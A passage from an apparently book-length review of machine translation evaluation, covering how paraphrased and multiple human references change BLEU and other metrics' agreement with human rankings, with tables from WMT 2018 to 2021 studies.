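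| All four at once | – | 0.75 |

Paraphrasing lowered adequacy by 3.5 points for WMT's translation and by 5.9 for the new one. The composites have much higher averages, but these are too high because the team chose the versions using the same ratings it reports. Taking the higher of two noisy ratings raises the average even when both versions are equally good. The best-rated paraphrase's average of 89.1 is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate than WMT's translation.

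### Agreement with the human ranking

Paraphrasing WMT's translation raised BLEU's Kendall τ with the human ranking from 0.72 to 0.79. Twenty-two systems form 231 pairs, so, ignoring ties, BLEU put about 32 pairs in the wrong order with the original reference and about 24 with the paraphrase. With an ordinary new translation by different people, it got about 28 wrong, which is half of the improvement. Paraphrasing that new translation corrected only about one more pair. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and a difference of a handful of pairs on one test set could be chance.

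The paraphrase with an adequacy of 81.8 ranked the systems as well as the composite rated 95.3. Freitag and colleagues therefore doubt that more adequate references necessarily produce more reliable scores. But adequacy does seem to help when the style stays the same. Among ordinary translations, τ rises from 0.72 to 0.76 to 0.78 as adequacy rises from 85.3 to 86.7 to 92.8. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, later found that higher-quality references improve agreement with raters on single segments, and Freitag (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, reported problems with poor references in some language pairs.

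Using several references did not help BLEU. The two translations together gave 0.75, slightly below the new translation alone, and the two paraphrases together did no better than the best single one. Two translators who both follow the English word order add little variety, which limits Papineni's remedy of adding references to cover legitimate variation. Adding the paraphrases to the translations changed little, because most of the n-grams that matched a paraphrase had already matched a translation. The team recommended a single paraphrased reference, since a composite of two costs more than twice as much.

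A τ over 22 systems mostly reflects easy comparisons between strong and weak systems, so the next table gives BLEU scores for only the seven that raters placed highest. The ratings are standardised.

| System | Raters | WMT's translation | Best-rated translation | Paraphrase of WMT's | Best-rated paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 42.3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Microsoft (sd) | 0.311 | 44.8 | 42.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
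| Microsoft (dl) | 0.296 | 44.8 | 42.2 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 38.3 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

With WMT's translation as the reference, BLEU ranked Facebook's system, which the raters ranked first, sixth of the seven. Of the 21 pairs in the table, BLEU agreed with the raters on 12, reversed 8 and tied 1, giving τ = 0.19. With the paraphrase as the reference, it agreed on 19 and tied 2, giving τ = 0.90. The raters barely separated MSRA, UCAM and NEU, but BLEU still agrees with the raters more often using the paraphrase if the three pairs among those systems are left out.

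Scoring against the best-rated translation also worked well, ranking Facebook first and matching the raters' order on 18 pairs (τ = 0.76). Neither column alone shows that literalness caused the misranking, because a more accurate reference in the usual style also removed most of it.

Scores from other metrics raise the same doubt. METEOR is an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so the team used 1 − TER, which is higher for better output. Each cell gives τ over the 22 systems.

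| Metric | WMT's translation | Best-rated translation | Paraphrase of WMT's | Best-rated paraphrase | Best-rated of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| METEOR | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| chrF | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 1 − TER | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Every metric except TER improved with the paraphrase of WMT's translation, including the embedding-based BERTScore and YiSi-1. But the best-rated translation gave the same gain for METEOR, BERTScore and YiSi-1, and a larger one for chrF. TER stayed at 0.71 with the paraphrase and fell to 0.67 with the best-rated paraphrase, possibly because nearly every sentence needs heavy editing to match a free paraphrase, which makes the edit count a poor guide to which output is better.

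The largest gains came from WMT's 2018 English–German test. The team had linguists paraphrase the references for the half originally written in English, and τ rose for all five metrics: from 0.75 to 0.91 for BLEU, 0.76 to 0.82 for chrF, 0.75 to 0.84 for METEOR, 0.80 to 0.90 for BERTScore and 0.82 to 0.91 for YiSi-1. This comparison is less clean than the 2019 one because WMT's 2018 raters judged text from both halves, and the paper does not state whether the scores with the original reference cover both halves or only the English-original one. If they cover both, some of the gain may come from dropping the German-original sentences.

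### Three systems that differ in naturalness

The leading WMT entrants used similar methods, so their outputs may not have differed much in how literal they were. For a sharper test, the team followed the 2019 post-editing study and built three English–German systems whose outputs did differ in this way. The first was a plain system trained on human-translated sentence pairs from WMT's 2014 data. The second added that study's post-editor, and the third instead added back-translated text to the training data. Raters scored the outputs on the 2019 test for adequacy, again from 0 to 100.

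| Scored by | Plain | Post-edited | Back-translation | Same order as raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 | – |
| BLEU, WMT's translation | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 | No |
| BLEU, best-rated translation | 35.0 | 32.1 | 34.9 | No |
| BLEU, best-rated of all four | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 | No |
| BLEU, paraphrase of WMT's | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 | Yes |
| BLEU, best-rated paraphrase | 12.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 | Yes |

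Raters ranked the system with back-translation first, the one with post-editing second and the plain system last. With WMT's translation as the reference, the plain system had the highest BLEU score, and the post-edited system scored 4.8 points lower.

This test separates accuracy from literalness, which comparing the 22 entrants could not do. The best-rated translation had an adequacy of 92.8, well above either paraphrase of a single translation, yet it still ranked the plain system first. The best-rated of all four, the most adequate reference in the study, moved back-translation narrowly into first place but left post-editing last. Only the references made entirely of paraphrases ranked the systems as the raters did. The paper describes all three failing references as negatively correlated with the raters, but this is wrong for the best-rated of all four, which agrees with the raters on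 two of the three pairs of systems.

The evidence has limits. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be right a sixth of the time. The two successful references also share material, because the best-rated paraphrase draws on the paraphrase of WMT's translation. And the team chose these systems because earlier work had already found that BLEU underrated their methods. The test is good evidence that a literal reference can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show how often this happens among ordinary systems. Freitag and colleagues suggest that researchers may have wrongly discarded methods that improved translation, and they released all their references so that others could check old decisions.

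### Measuring literalness by alignment distance

The study includes two checks that a benchmark builder can reuse. One of them needs only the source text, the reference and a word aligner, a program that links each source word to its counterpart in the translation. The team trained an aligner called fast-align on WMT's 2014 English–German sentence pairs and measured how far apart the linked words were. The paper describes the distance in one sentence. On its most direct reading, if a link joins the word at position i in the source to the word at position j in the translation, the score for N links is

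d = (1/N) × Σ |i − j|

A translation that follows the source word for word scores near zero. For the Harlem headline, with links drawn by hand and punctuation marks counted as words, the literal reference has 14 links. Only three of them join different positions, each one place apart, so d = 3/14 = 0.2. In the paraphrase that opens with *Die Probleme*, "struggle" moves from position 12 to position 2 and the bells move from 2 to 8. Its 13 links have a total distance of 71, so d = 71/13 = 5.5.

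Over the whole test, the team measured these averages:

| Reference | Average alignment distance |
|---|---|
| WMT's translation | 5.17 |
| New translation | 5.27 |
| Paraphrase of WMT's translation | 6.43 |
| Paraphrase of the new translation | 6.88 |

Even the ordinary translations score far from zero, because most sentences are longer than a headline, German puts many verbs at the end, and automatic aligners make mistakes. The two translations score almost the same, although WMT's translators translated documents in order and the new linguists saw shuffled sentences. Both paraphrases score more than a point higher.

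The measure is useful for comparing references for the same source, but it has weaknesses. A longer translation pushes later words further from their counterparts even if their order is unchanged, and rewriting can add words, as it did in the Harlem paraphrases. An aligner trained on ordinary translations may also link free paraphrases badly, which could add distance unrelated to structure. A larger distance also did not mean a better reference. The paraphrase of the new translation was the freest of the four, yet it ranked the 22 systems slightly less accurately than the paraphrase of WMT's translation.

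### Which four-word sequences match

The other check needs the output of one good system. The team scored Facebook's winning entry with BLEU and listed the 4-grams that most often matched the reference, counting punctuation marks as words.

| Against ordinary translations | Matches | Against paraphrases | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *, sagte er .* (", he said.") | 28 | *Wheeling, West Virginia* | 3 |
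| *", sagte er* (closing quotation mark, then "he said") | 14 | *von Christine Blasey Ford* ("from Christine Blasey Ford") | 3 |
| *fügte hinzu, dass* ("added that") | 8 | *Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5* ("7.5 magnitude earthquake") | 3 |

The matches with ordinary translations are stock phrases for reporting speech, which appear when the output and the reference both keep the English sentence structure, with the quotation before the speaker. The team notes that a system needs these matches to score above 40. A system that names the speaker first, or uses German reported speech, loses them without making a mistake. The matches with the paraphrases are mostly content, such as names, places and figures. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the inspection on two other systems and found the same contrast.

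The lists suggest that a paraphrased reference works mainly by no longer rewarding the literal system for copying the source's structure. It may not reward natural output very much, because two free translations of a sentence seldom share long sequences, as the Harlem example showed. The remaining matches are largely expressions that can't be rephrased, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", so part of the score depends on whether a system gets names and numbers right.

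This also explains why the scores are so low and so close together. The top seven entrants of 2019 score between 42.4 and 46.0 against WMT's translation, but between 13.3 and 15.1 against its paraphrase. The three systems in the naturalness test are only 0.4 points apart. The relative range is wider with the paraphrase, where the highest of the seven scores is 14% above the lowest, compared with 8% for the translation. But a score that depends on fewer matches is also more exposed to chance, and the 2020 study includes no significance test for these gaps. The follow-up by Freitag's group partly addresses this problem by reporting a gap of 0.3 points as statistically significant, and a second set of paraphrases confirmed the direction. Developers who usually ignore differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point would have to adjust to the smaller scale.

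### Lower adequacy and the raters' own preferences

Raters found the paraphrased references less adequate, which makes them an odd standard of quality. Freitag and colleagues reply that the lower ratings may come partly from the rating method. A translation that follows the source word order is easy to check phrase by phrase, but with a restructured one the rater has to work out whether the meaning is the same. They end by warning that human evaluation is probably less reliable for complex translations, and suggest that finer ratings might correct a bias towards sentences that are easy to judge.

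In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected such ratings for WMT's 2020 English–German test. There were ten entries: seven machine translations, two ordinary human translations, and a paraphrase of WMT's reference that linguists had written under the "as much as possible" instructions. Four groups rated all ten. WMT's own raters were a mix of researchers and translators. Crowd workers and six professional translators gave scores from 0 to 6, and six other professional translators marked errors under MQM, where a lower score is better. Each professional group rated every segment three times. The table gives the three human versions and the best machine translation.

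| Version | WMT's raters (rank of 10) | Crowd workers (rank of 10) | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM penalty | Accuracy part | Fluency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second translation | 1 | 1 | 5.16 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| WMT's reference | 4 | 2 | 4.90 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 4.32 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Best machine translation | 3 | 3 | 3.95 | 2.02 | 1.40 | 0.61 |

WMT's raters ranked the paraphrase last, below every machine translation, while both groups of professionals ranked it third, above all the machine translations. This supports the argument that less careful rating favours literal text. The crowd workers ranked the paraphrase fifth, with a score close to those of the machine translations around it, although the 2021 study attributes the bias to crowd workers. WMT's researchers and translators were the harshest group, and their ranking is also the noisiest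 because they supplied fewer than one usable rating for every two segments.

The professional ratings support only part of the team's reply. Even when raters had to mark specific errors, they gave the paraphrase a worse accuracy score than the reference it came from (0.91 against 0.58) and twice the penalty for major errors. Rewriting a sentence as much as possible sometimes changes its meaning. The raters also marked more fluency errors in the paraphrase. A paraphrased reference is therefore not necessarily better German, and the 2020 study never measured fluency. If the paraphrase improves the ranking of systems, this is more likely because it is further from the English structure than because its style is better.

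Raters' preferences also affect the test of the metrics, because the 2020 study treats WMT's human ranking as the truth. If the 2019 raters favoured source-like sentences, they ranked the more natural systems too low. A paraphrased reference, which stops rewarding literal output, should then have agreed with their ranking less than the original reference did. It agreed more, so this bias probably hid part of the gain rather than creating it. The three-system test supports that reading, since the raters preferred the more natural systems despite any such bias.

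### The 2020 test set

WMT tested the idea again by supplying the new paraphrase to everyone who entered its yearly metrics competition. Freitag had provided the paraphrase and co-authored the results paper, *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared each metric's scores with WMT's human scores for eleven English–German systems, after removing three whose quality was far from the rest. The figures are Pearson correlations.

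| Metric | WMT's reference | Second translation | Paraphrase | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| chrF | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.883 | – |
| YiSi-1 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.885 |
| COMET | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.864 |

The 2019 gain did not recur. The paraphrase helped chrF slightly and made almost no difference to BLEU, YiSi-1 or COMET. The correlation for CharacTER, a metric based on character edits, fell from 0.868 to 0.835. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the earlier study used Kendall's τ and twice as many systems, but a robust effect should still have appeared in some form.

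Two explanations are plausible. The 2020 raters may have been a poor standard, since they ranked the paraphrase last and their ranking correlated weakly with the professionals' MQM ranking. Alternatively, the 2020 systems may have been equally literal, in which case a literal reference would have favoured none of them. Comparing paraphrase-based scores with the professionals' ratings of the same outputs would help decide between the two explanations.

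Mathur's team added human translations to the list of systems. With the second translation as the reference, BLEU ranked nine machine translations above WMT's own reference, a problem that the call for entries from WMT (2020) had already described. With the paraphrase as the reference, both human translations ranked above every machine translation. The following correlations include one human translation among the systems.

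| Human translation added | Reference | BLEU | YiSi-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second translation | WMT's reference | 0.458 | 0.640 |
| Second translation | Paraphrase | 0.868 | 0.895 |
| WMT's reference | Second translation | 0.672 | 0.830 |
| WMT's reference | Paraphrase | 0.665 | 0.697 |

The paraphrase almost doubled BLEU's correlation when the added text was the second translation, but did not improve it when the added text was WMT's reference. This is probably because the linguists wrote the paraphrase from WMT's reference. Some of the original wording survives, which raises the score of WMT's reference when a metric compares the two. Most metrics did score WMT's reference above the second translation, contrary to the raters' judgments. The result for the second translation is fairer evidence because the paraphrase was not based on that text.

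Mathur and colleagues also had ten professional linguists re-rate the two best machine translations and WMT's reference. WMT's original raters had scored the reference lowest of the three, at 85.1 against 87.4 and 88.6. The professionals scored it highest, at 84.1 against 73.7 and 74.7. The metrics gave the same order when they scored against the paraphrase. The paraphrase overlaps with the reference it was made from, which weakens that agreement, but the overlap cannot explain why the professionals preferred the reference.

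All of these tests cover translation from English into German, two related languages that often allow the same word order, and Freitag worked on each of them. The 2020 follow-up leaves other language pairs as an open question. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020), from a different group, tested translation into English. Human paraphrases gave the best BLEU results for ranking systems there too, but the gains were "relatively limited".

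## A system developed against paraphrased references

The experiments so far compared finished systems. During development, though, developers make many decisions by automatic score, usually against literal references, and may discard more natural options as a result. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag and colleagues tested whether the reference affects those decisions. They rebuilt the system that had won WMT's 2019 English–German contest twice, making each design choice by BLEU, once against standard references and once against paraphrased ones. They made the choices on WMT's 2018 test and checked the result on the 2019 test.

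### Cleaning, back-translation and fine-tuning

The winning entry, from Facebook, combined five techniques. The first was data cleaning, which discards badly matched sentence pairs from web training text. Cleaning mainly removes errors, so the style of the reference should matter least at this step.

The second was back-translation, which adds training pairs of original German text and its machine translation into English. The table shows how BLEU changed when Freitag's team added these pairs.

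| Test set | English-original text, standard reference | German-original text, standard reference | English-original text, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −2.8 | +5.9 | +0.2 |
| 2019 | −2.9 | +7.5 | +0.5 |

A developer who relied on the first column would drop back-translation, while one who relied on the last would keep it. Edunov's raters had preferred the output of systems with back-translation, so the paraphrased reference leads to the better decision. But on the test used for that decision, back-translation scores only 0.2 points higher with the paraphrased reference, and 2.8 points lower with the standard one.

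Fine-tuning briefly continues training on a small amount of text that resembles the test. Facebook's team used WMT's older test sets, which mix original and translated German. A system that trains on the translated half is likely to pick up the translators' habits, so this step can also make output more or less literal. The size of fine-tuning's effect in the experiment is uncertain because the figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table.

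### Why averaging several models favours common wording

An ensemble is a group of models that translate together. Before choosing each word, the program averages the probabilities that the M models give to every candidate word w:

p(w) = (1/M) × (p₁(w) + p₂(w) + … + p_M(w))

*SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes ensembles of three to eight models that differ mostly in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Almost all leading entrants used ensembles. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Tencent's 2018 entry combined up to 72 models.

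In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, ensembling raised BLEU with standard references but lowered it with paraphrased ones, by 0.1 points on the 2018 test and 0.3 on the 2019 test. A loss of 0.1 is too small to justify rejecting a technique, though the 2019 test also showed a loss.

The Harlem headline shows how averaging could produce this result. Suppose two models have written *Die* and must choose the next word. *Glocken* (bells) follows the English order, while *Probleme* and *Kirchen* (churches) begin the linguists' two paraphrases. The probabilities are invented.

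| Next word | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glocken* | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *Probleme* | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| *Kirchen* | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Each model alone would begin with a natural rendering, but the ensemble begins with the literal one, which neither model preferred. Models trained from different starting points may favour different ways of restructuring a sentence, but there is usually only one way to follow the source, and every model gives it a fair probability.

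Even single models lean towards literal wording. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", an idiom for something people could see coming. The model translated the phrase as "with announcement" and gave that sentence a log-probability of −2.8. It gave −18.1 and −18.7 to the sentences of two human translators, who wrote "predictably" and "on cue". *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) traces the lack of variety in machine output to the practice of searching for the most probable translation in order to raise BLEU.

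Averaging also cancels mistakes that only one model makes, which is the usual reason for ensembling. A developer who stops ensembling to get more natural output may therefore lose some accuracy, and a BLEU change of 0.1 or 0.3 cannot show how much.

### Choosing among candidate translations

In reranking, the last technique, the system produces a list of candidate translations and uses additional models to pick one. Facebook's entry combined three scores: the translation model's own probability, the probability that a German-to-English model would turn the candidate back into the source, and the probability of the candidate under a German language model. The second score probably favours literal candidates, since a sentence that mirrors the English is easier to turn back into it. The third favours ordinary German. Developers usually try different weights for the three scores and keep those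 that give the highest BLEU. A literal reference can therefore lead to weights that favour literal candidates, without anyone intending it.

The 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues shows how much the selection rule can matter. They drew 1,000 candidate translations of each sentence from one model, scored each candidate using all the others as references, and kept the one with the highest average score. They repeated this with several metrics, including BLEU and two versions of BLEURT, a learned metric. Professional translators then rated the results under MQM. The figures below are for English–German, with BLEU measured against a standard reference.

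| Translation | BLEU | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Usual search for the most probable output | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| Candidates selected by BLEU | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| Candidates selected by BLEURT (v0.1) | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| Candidates selected by BLEURT (v0.2) | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| A second human translation | 31.5 | 0.39 |

Both BLEURT selections were significantly better than the usual search, although one scored five BLEU points lower and the other nearly nine. The model assigned both a much lower probability than its usual output. Selecting by BLEU gave a small improvement that was not significant. The gains from German into English were small (a penalty of 0.27 to 0.30, against 0.35), and BLEU again fell by about five points.

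### The two finished systems

In the main experiment, raters scored the quality of 1,000 sentences from each of the two rebuilt systems and chose the more fluent version of each sentence.

| Measure | Developed with standard references | Developed with paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| Human quality rating | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

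Google's translation researchers usually rate quality from 0 to 6. In their 2021 study of human evaluation, Freitag and colleagues define a 4 as a translation that keeps most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes. The gain of 0.45 is about a quarter of the gap between the weaker system's score and a perfect 6.

Standard BLEU would have ranked the system that raters preferred below all of the top seven entrants of 2019, and most teams would have abandoned it long before a human evaluation. Linguists score even lower when they write as freely as they can. WMT noted in its instructions for the 2020 metrics competition that BLEU, with an ordinary translation as the reference, ranked all 14 machine translations above the human paraphrase.

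A correlation study measures how well a reference ranks existing systems. This experiment shows that the reference also affects which systems get built, because small decisions about training data, ensembling and reranking add up. The two versions started from the same components and ended 5.2 BLEU points apart. If most teams at WMT 2020 developed their systems with standard BLEU, that may be why a paraphrased reference barely changed the rankings there.

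### How far the result can be trusted

With the paraphrased reference, the better system scores only 0.3 points higher than the other. The gap is statistically significant, but a developer normally compares dozens of variants, and some will gain 0.3 points by luck.

Each item received a single rating, but across 1,000 sentences a fluency preference of 64% to 27% is far too wide to come from random disagreement. Several ratings per item would show whether a few raters who strongly prefer free translation had shaped the result, though earlier evidence suggests that raters more often err by marking free translations down.

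The developer who follows standard references in this experiment does so more strictly than most real developers. Facebook's team, for example, kept back-translation in its winning entry despite its effect on source-original BLEU. The comparison therefore shows how far literal references can mislead a team that relies on them alone, and it probably overstates the harm to teams that also consult human raters.

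Freitag and colleagues warn of "metric honeypots", poor systems that still score well. Paraphrased references seem vulnerable to this, because most of the long matches that survive paraphrasing are names, places and figures. A system could copy those correctly, write clumsy German around them and lose few points. The raters confirmed that this had not happened to the final system, but they can't check every intermediate choice. The experiment also covers only English–German. In a language pair with very different word order, a translator has to restructure most sentences anyway, so paraphrasing might change less.

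Some users want a literal translation. *Google Translate Improvement Via Paraphrasing*, an article in the language-industry trade publication Slator, lists texts for language learners, pharmaceutical documents, and dubbing that must match what a speaker is doing on screen. Developing a system against paraphrased references would make it less suitable for all of these. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), which Freitag co-wrote, treats accuracy and naturalness as separate goals that a system must trade off, and notes that different domains need different notions of naturalness. It defines naturalness by comparing a system's whole output with ordinary text in the target language, which requires no reference translation.

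### What happened to paraphrased references after 2020

Paraphrased references did not become a regular part of WMT's test sets. Google's repository for them, *wmt19-paraphrased-references*, lists paraphrases only for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 English–German tests. WMT provided several English–German references in 2021, but those were independent translations, according to *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on sign language translation benchmarks.

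Cost is the most likely reason. Freitag told Slator that people kept asking for paraphrases in other language pairs, which would be "costly" and "definitely not feasible" even for Google. The 2020 metrics competition run by Mathur and colleagues covered 18 language pairs, most with between 1,000 and 2,000 segments. Paraphrasing them all would have meant rewriting roughly 18,000 to 36,000 segments, on top of translating them, and WMT needs new test sets every year. Machine-written paraphrases are cheaper, but when Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (*ParBLEU*, 2020) added them to three metrics for the same competition, the gains were "not systematic".

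Learned metrics offered another way around the problem. When the 2020 competition scored the human paraphrase against ordinary references, Mathur and colleagues found that only the COMET metrics and an extended version of BLEURT gave it scores that reflected its quality. With such a metric, a developer could credit natural wording without commissioning new references. Freitag's own group did this in the 2021 study of candidate selection, which used BLEURT to choose translations and reported scores against WMT's standard references.

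Freitag also told Slator that the 2020 work was a trial for Google's production system, and that the team hoped to add the improvements to Google Translate early the following year. Other developers tried to make output more natural without changing the references. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reviews several attempts, including a 2022 method by Freitag's group that tags training examples much as Riley's team did. In 2024, another group reranked candidate translations for naturalness and reported a considerable loss of translation quality.

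The paraphrases have also been used to test metrics. *Beyond BLEU* uses the 2019 set to check whether a metric gives similar scores to different wordings of the same content, which requires several valid versions of each sentence. The set has six additional references per segment, but three are the composites, so removing duplicates left an average of 3.46 different versions.

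## More references, better references and machine-written paraphrases

Paraphrasing references by hand was too expensive to spread beyond English–German. A more obvious remedy, which Papineni had in mind from the start, is to collect enough references that any good translation will resemble one of them. Researchers have tried this with extra translators, annotation software and paraphrasing models. Others have asked whether the money would be better spent on a single excellent reference.

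### What BLEU counts when there are several references

With several references, BLEU credits an n-gram that occurs in any of them, up to the largest number of times it occurs in a single one. If one reference contains *die* twice and another contains it once, BLEU credits at most two occurrences in the output. The brevity penalty uses the reference whose length is closest to the output's.

An extra reference can therefore add matches but never remove existing ones. The table uses the Harlem headline to show why this matters, scoring the literal output and the linguists' second paraphrase against four sets of references. The second literal reference is invented: "Die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen, weil Kirchen in Harlem ums Überleben kämpfen" ("because churches in Harlem are fighting for survival").

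| References | Literal output | Second paraphrase | Literal output's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 54.8 | 20.0 | 34.8 |
| Two literal | 57.7 | 20.5 | 37.2 |
| Literal and natural | 59.2 | 27.4 | 31.8 |
| Natural | 33.5 | 22.0 | 11.5 |

A second literal reference widens the literal output's lead over the paraphrase. Both translators put the bells first, so the new reference adds a few words but no new sentence structure, and the literal output, which already has that structure, gains most. Adding the natural reference raises the paraphrase's score by 7.4 points, but it also raises the literal output's by 4.4, because the natural reference is exactly as long as that output and removes its brevity penalty. The lead shrinks substantially only when the natural reference replaces the literal one. This fits the 2019 English–German results, where scoring against a paraphrased reference alone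 ranked systems better than scoring against all four references together.

### Billions of translations of one sentence

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to list nearly every correct translation of a sentence. They argued that metrics such as BLEU compute sensible distances and fail only because they have too few references.

Their annotators started with short phrases and built longer ones from them. For the Spanish *el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi*, an annotator types English equivalents of *primer ministro* ("prime minister", "premier", "head of government" and so on), which the software saves as a card. The annotator then uses the card in larger patterns, such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy", and combines these with the name. Five terms for the office, two patterns, two forms of the name and three arrangements of name, title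 and comma already give 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 versions of the phrase.

The software stores the result as a network in which each path is one translation. To score an output, a program finds the path that the output can match with the fewest word edits and divides the number of edits by the length of that path, so a perfect translation should score zero.

The annotators built networks for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. After Dreyer and Marcu merged all the annotators' work, the median network contained over 20 billion translations. On the 82 test sentences per language, machine translations were on average about 1.9 times as far from the network as human translations were. The corresponding ratio was about 1.4 for BLEU with three references and below 1.2 with one.

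HyTER's advantage was smaller when it predicted how much editing a single sentence needed. Its correlation was higher than four-reference BLEU's for Chinese (0.708 against 0.608) but lower for Arabic (0.643 against 0.675), even though BLEU used only four ordinary human translations and HyTER used billions of generated ones.

Annotation time was the main obstacle. Each sentence took two or three annotators a total of 4 to 7.5 hours. At that rate, the 1,997 sentences of WMT's 2019 English–German test would take 8,000 to 15,000 hours, or about four to seven years of full-time work for one person.

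Even these networks lacked translations that professionals had written independently. The edit distance from such a translation to the nearest path averaged 19% of the path's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "this" for "that". The number of paths probably overstates coverage, because it comes largely from multiplying local choices. A free translation that begins with a different part of the sentence may still lie outside the network.

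### References written by a paraphrasing model

Software that paraphrases whole sentences might supply extra references at almost no cost. Bawden and colleagues tested this in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*. They trained models on about 20 million English sentences paired with paraphrases, used the models to rewrite the English references from WMT 2019, and added up to 20 rewritten versions to each original. They then calculated multi-reference BLEU for every system that translated into English and measured its Pearson correlation with human ratings.

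The four methods encouraged variety in different ways. One took the model's most probable paraphrases. Two had the model generate sentences of different types, grouped by meaning or by grammatical structure. The fourth drew each word at random from the more likely options. In the table, adequacy is the raters' score out of 100 for how well the paraphrases kept the reference's meaning, based on 100 German–English items. Diversity runs from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common). The gains are increases in correlation over single-reference BLEU from adding five paraphrases.

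| Method | Adequacy | Diversity of wording | Average gain | Largest gain for one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 91.7 | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.059 |
| Varied by meaning | 90.1 | 0.24 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Varied by structure | 88.0 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| Random sampling | 85.0 | 0.41 | 0.024 | 0.067 |

The most diverse paraphrases helped most even though they were the least faithful, and Bawden and colleagues found the same trend when they varied the number of paraphrases. The trend is weak, since the averages in the table differ by only 0.004. Finnish–English and Gujarati–English did not improve, and 10 or 20 paraphrases worked no better than five. Even with the extra references, BLEU remained far behind the best metrics of 2019.

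The team also collected phrases that at least 75% of the better systems had used but the reference lacked, and made the model write paraphrases containing them. These references were much less diverse than the sampled ones, yet their average gain was slightly larger (0.025). The method isn't practical, because it requires knowing which systems are good before evaluating them, but the result suggests that variety helps only where it overlaps with what good systems write.

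Extra references also help poor translations, because each one contains n-grams that a bad output may happen to share. On single sentences, the paraphrases corrected up to 9.6% of BLEU's comparisons between two translations and made almost as many wrong. Even paraphrases that native speakers had written to be as different as possible corrected 8.3% and made 6.5% wrong.

*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) proposes adding references to language-generation benchmarks in general, not only translation, and points out that WMT's 2022 Chinese–English test had only one English reference per sentence. Current language models could write much freer paraphrases than the models of 2020, but BLEU would still credit a literal output for matching the literal reference if that reference stays in the set. If machine-written paraphrases replace it, the benchmark will reward the paraphrasing model's own style.

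### Scoring with the paraphrasing model itself

Matt Post, a co-author of the 2020 study, took another approach in the same year when he and Brian Thompson introduced the metric Prism. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, describe Prism as a paraphrasing model that scores the system's output given the human reference. Instead of generating references, the model calculates how probable each successive word of the output would be if the output were a paraphrase of the human reference.

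Prism does not need a list of translations written in advance. A restructured sentence can score well even if nobody wrote it down, as long as the model rates it as a plausible paraphrase. The bias towards literal output may remain, because a near copy of a literal reference is also a very plausible paraphrase of it. Prism should still depend less than BLEU on the exact wording of the reference, and the 2021 competition made it possible to test this.

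### Good and bad references at WMT, 2021 to 2023

WMT had two references for English–German news in 2021. Professional translators marking errors under MQM rated one of them, reference A, below two machine translations. The other was probably an edited machine translation. Microsoft and Google therefore paid for two more, C and D, which the annotators rated as the best translations in the test. The table gives each reference's MQM penalty and the share of system pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as the annotators did.

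| Reference | MQM penalty | BLEU | BERTScore | YiSi-1 | Prism | Average of 13 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

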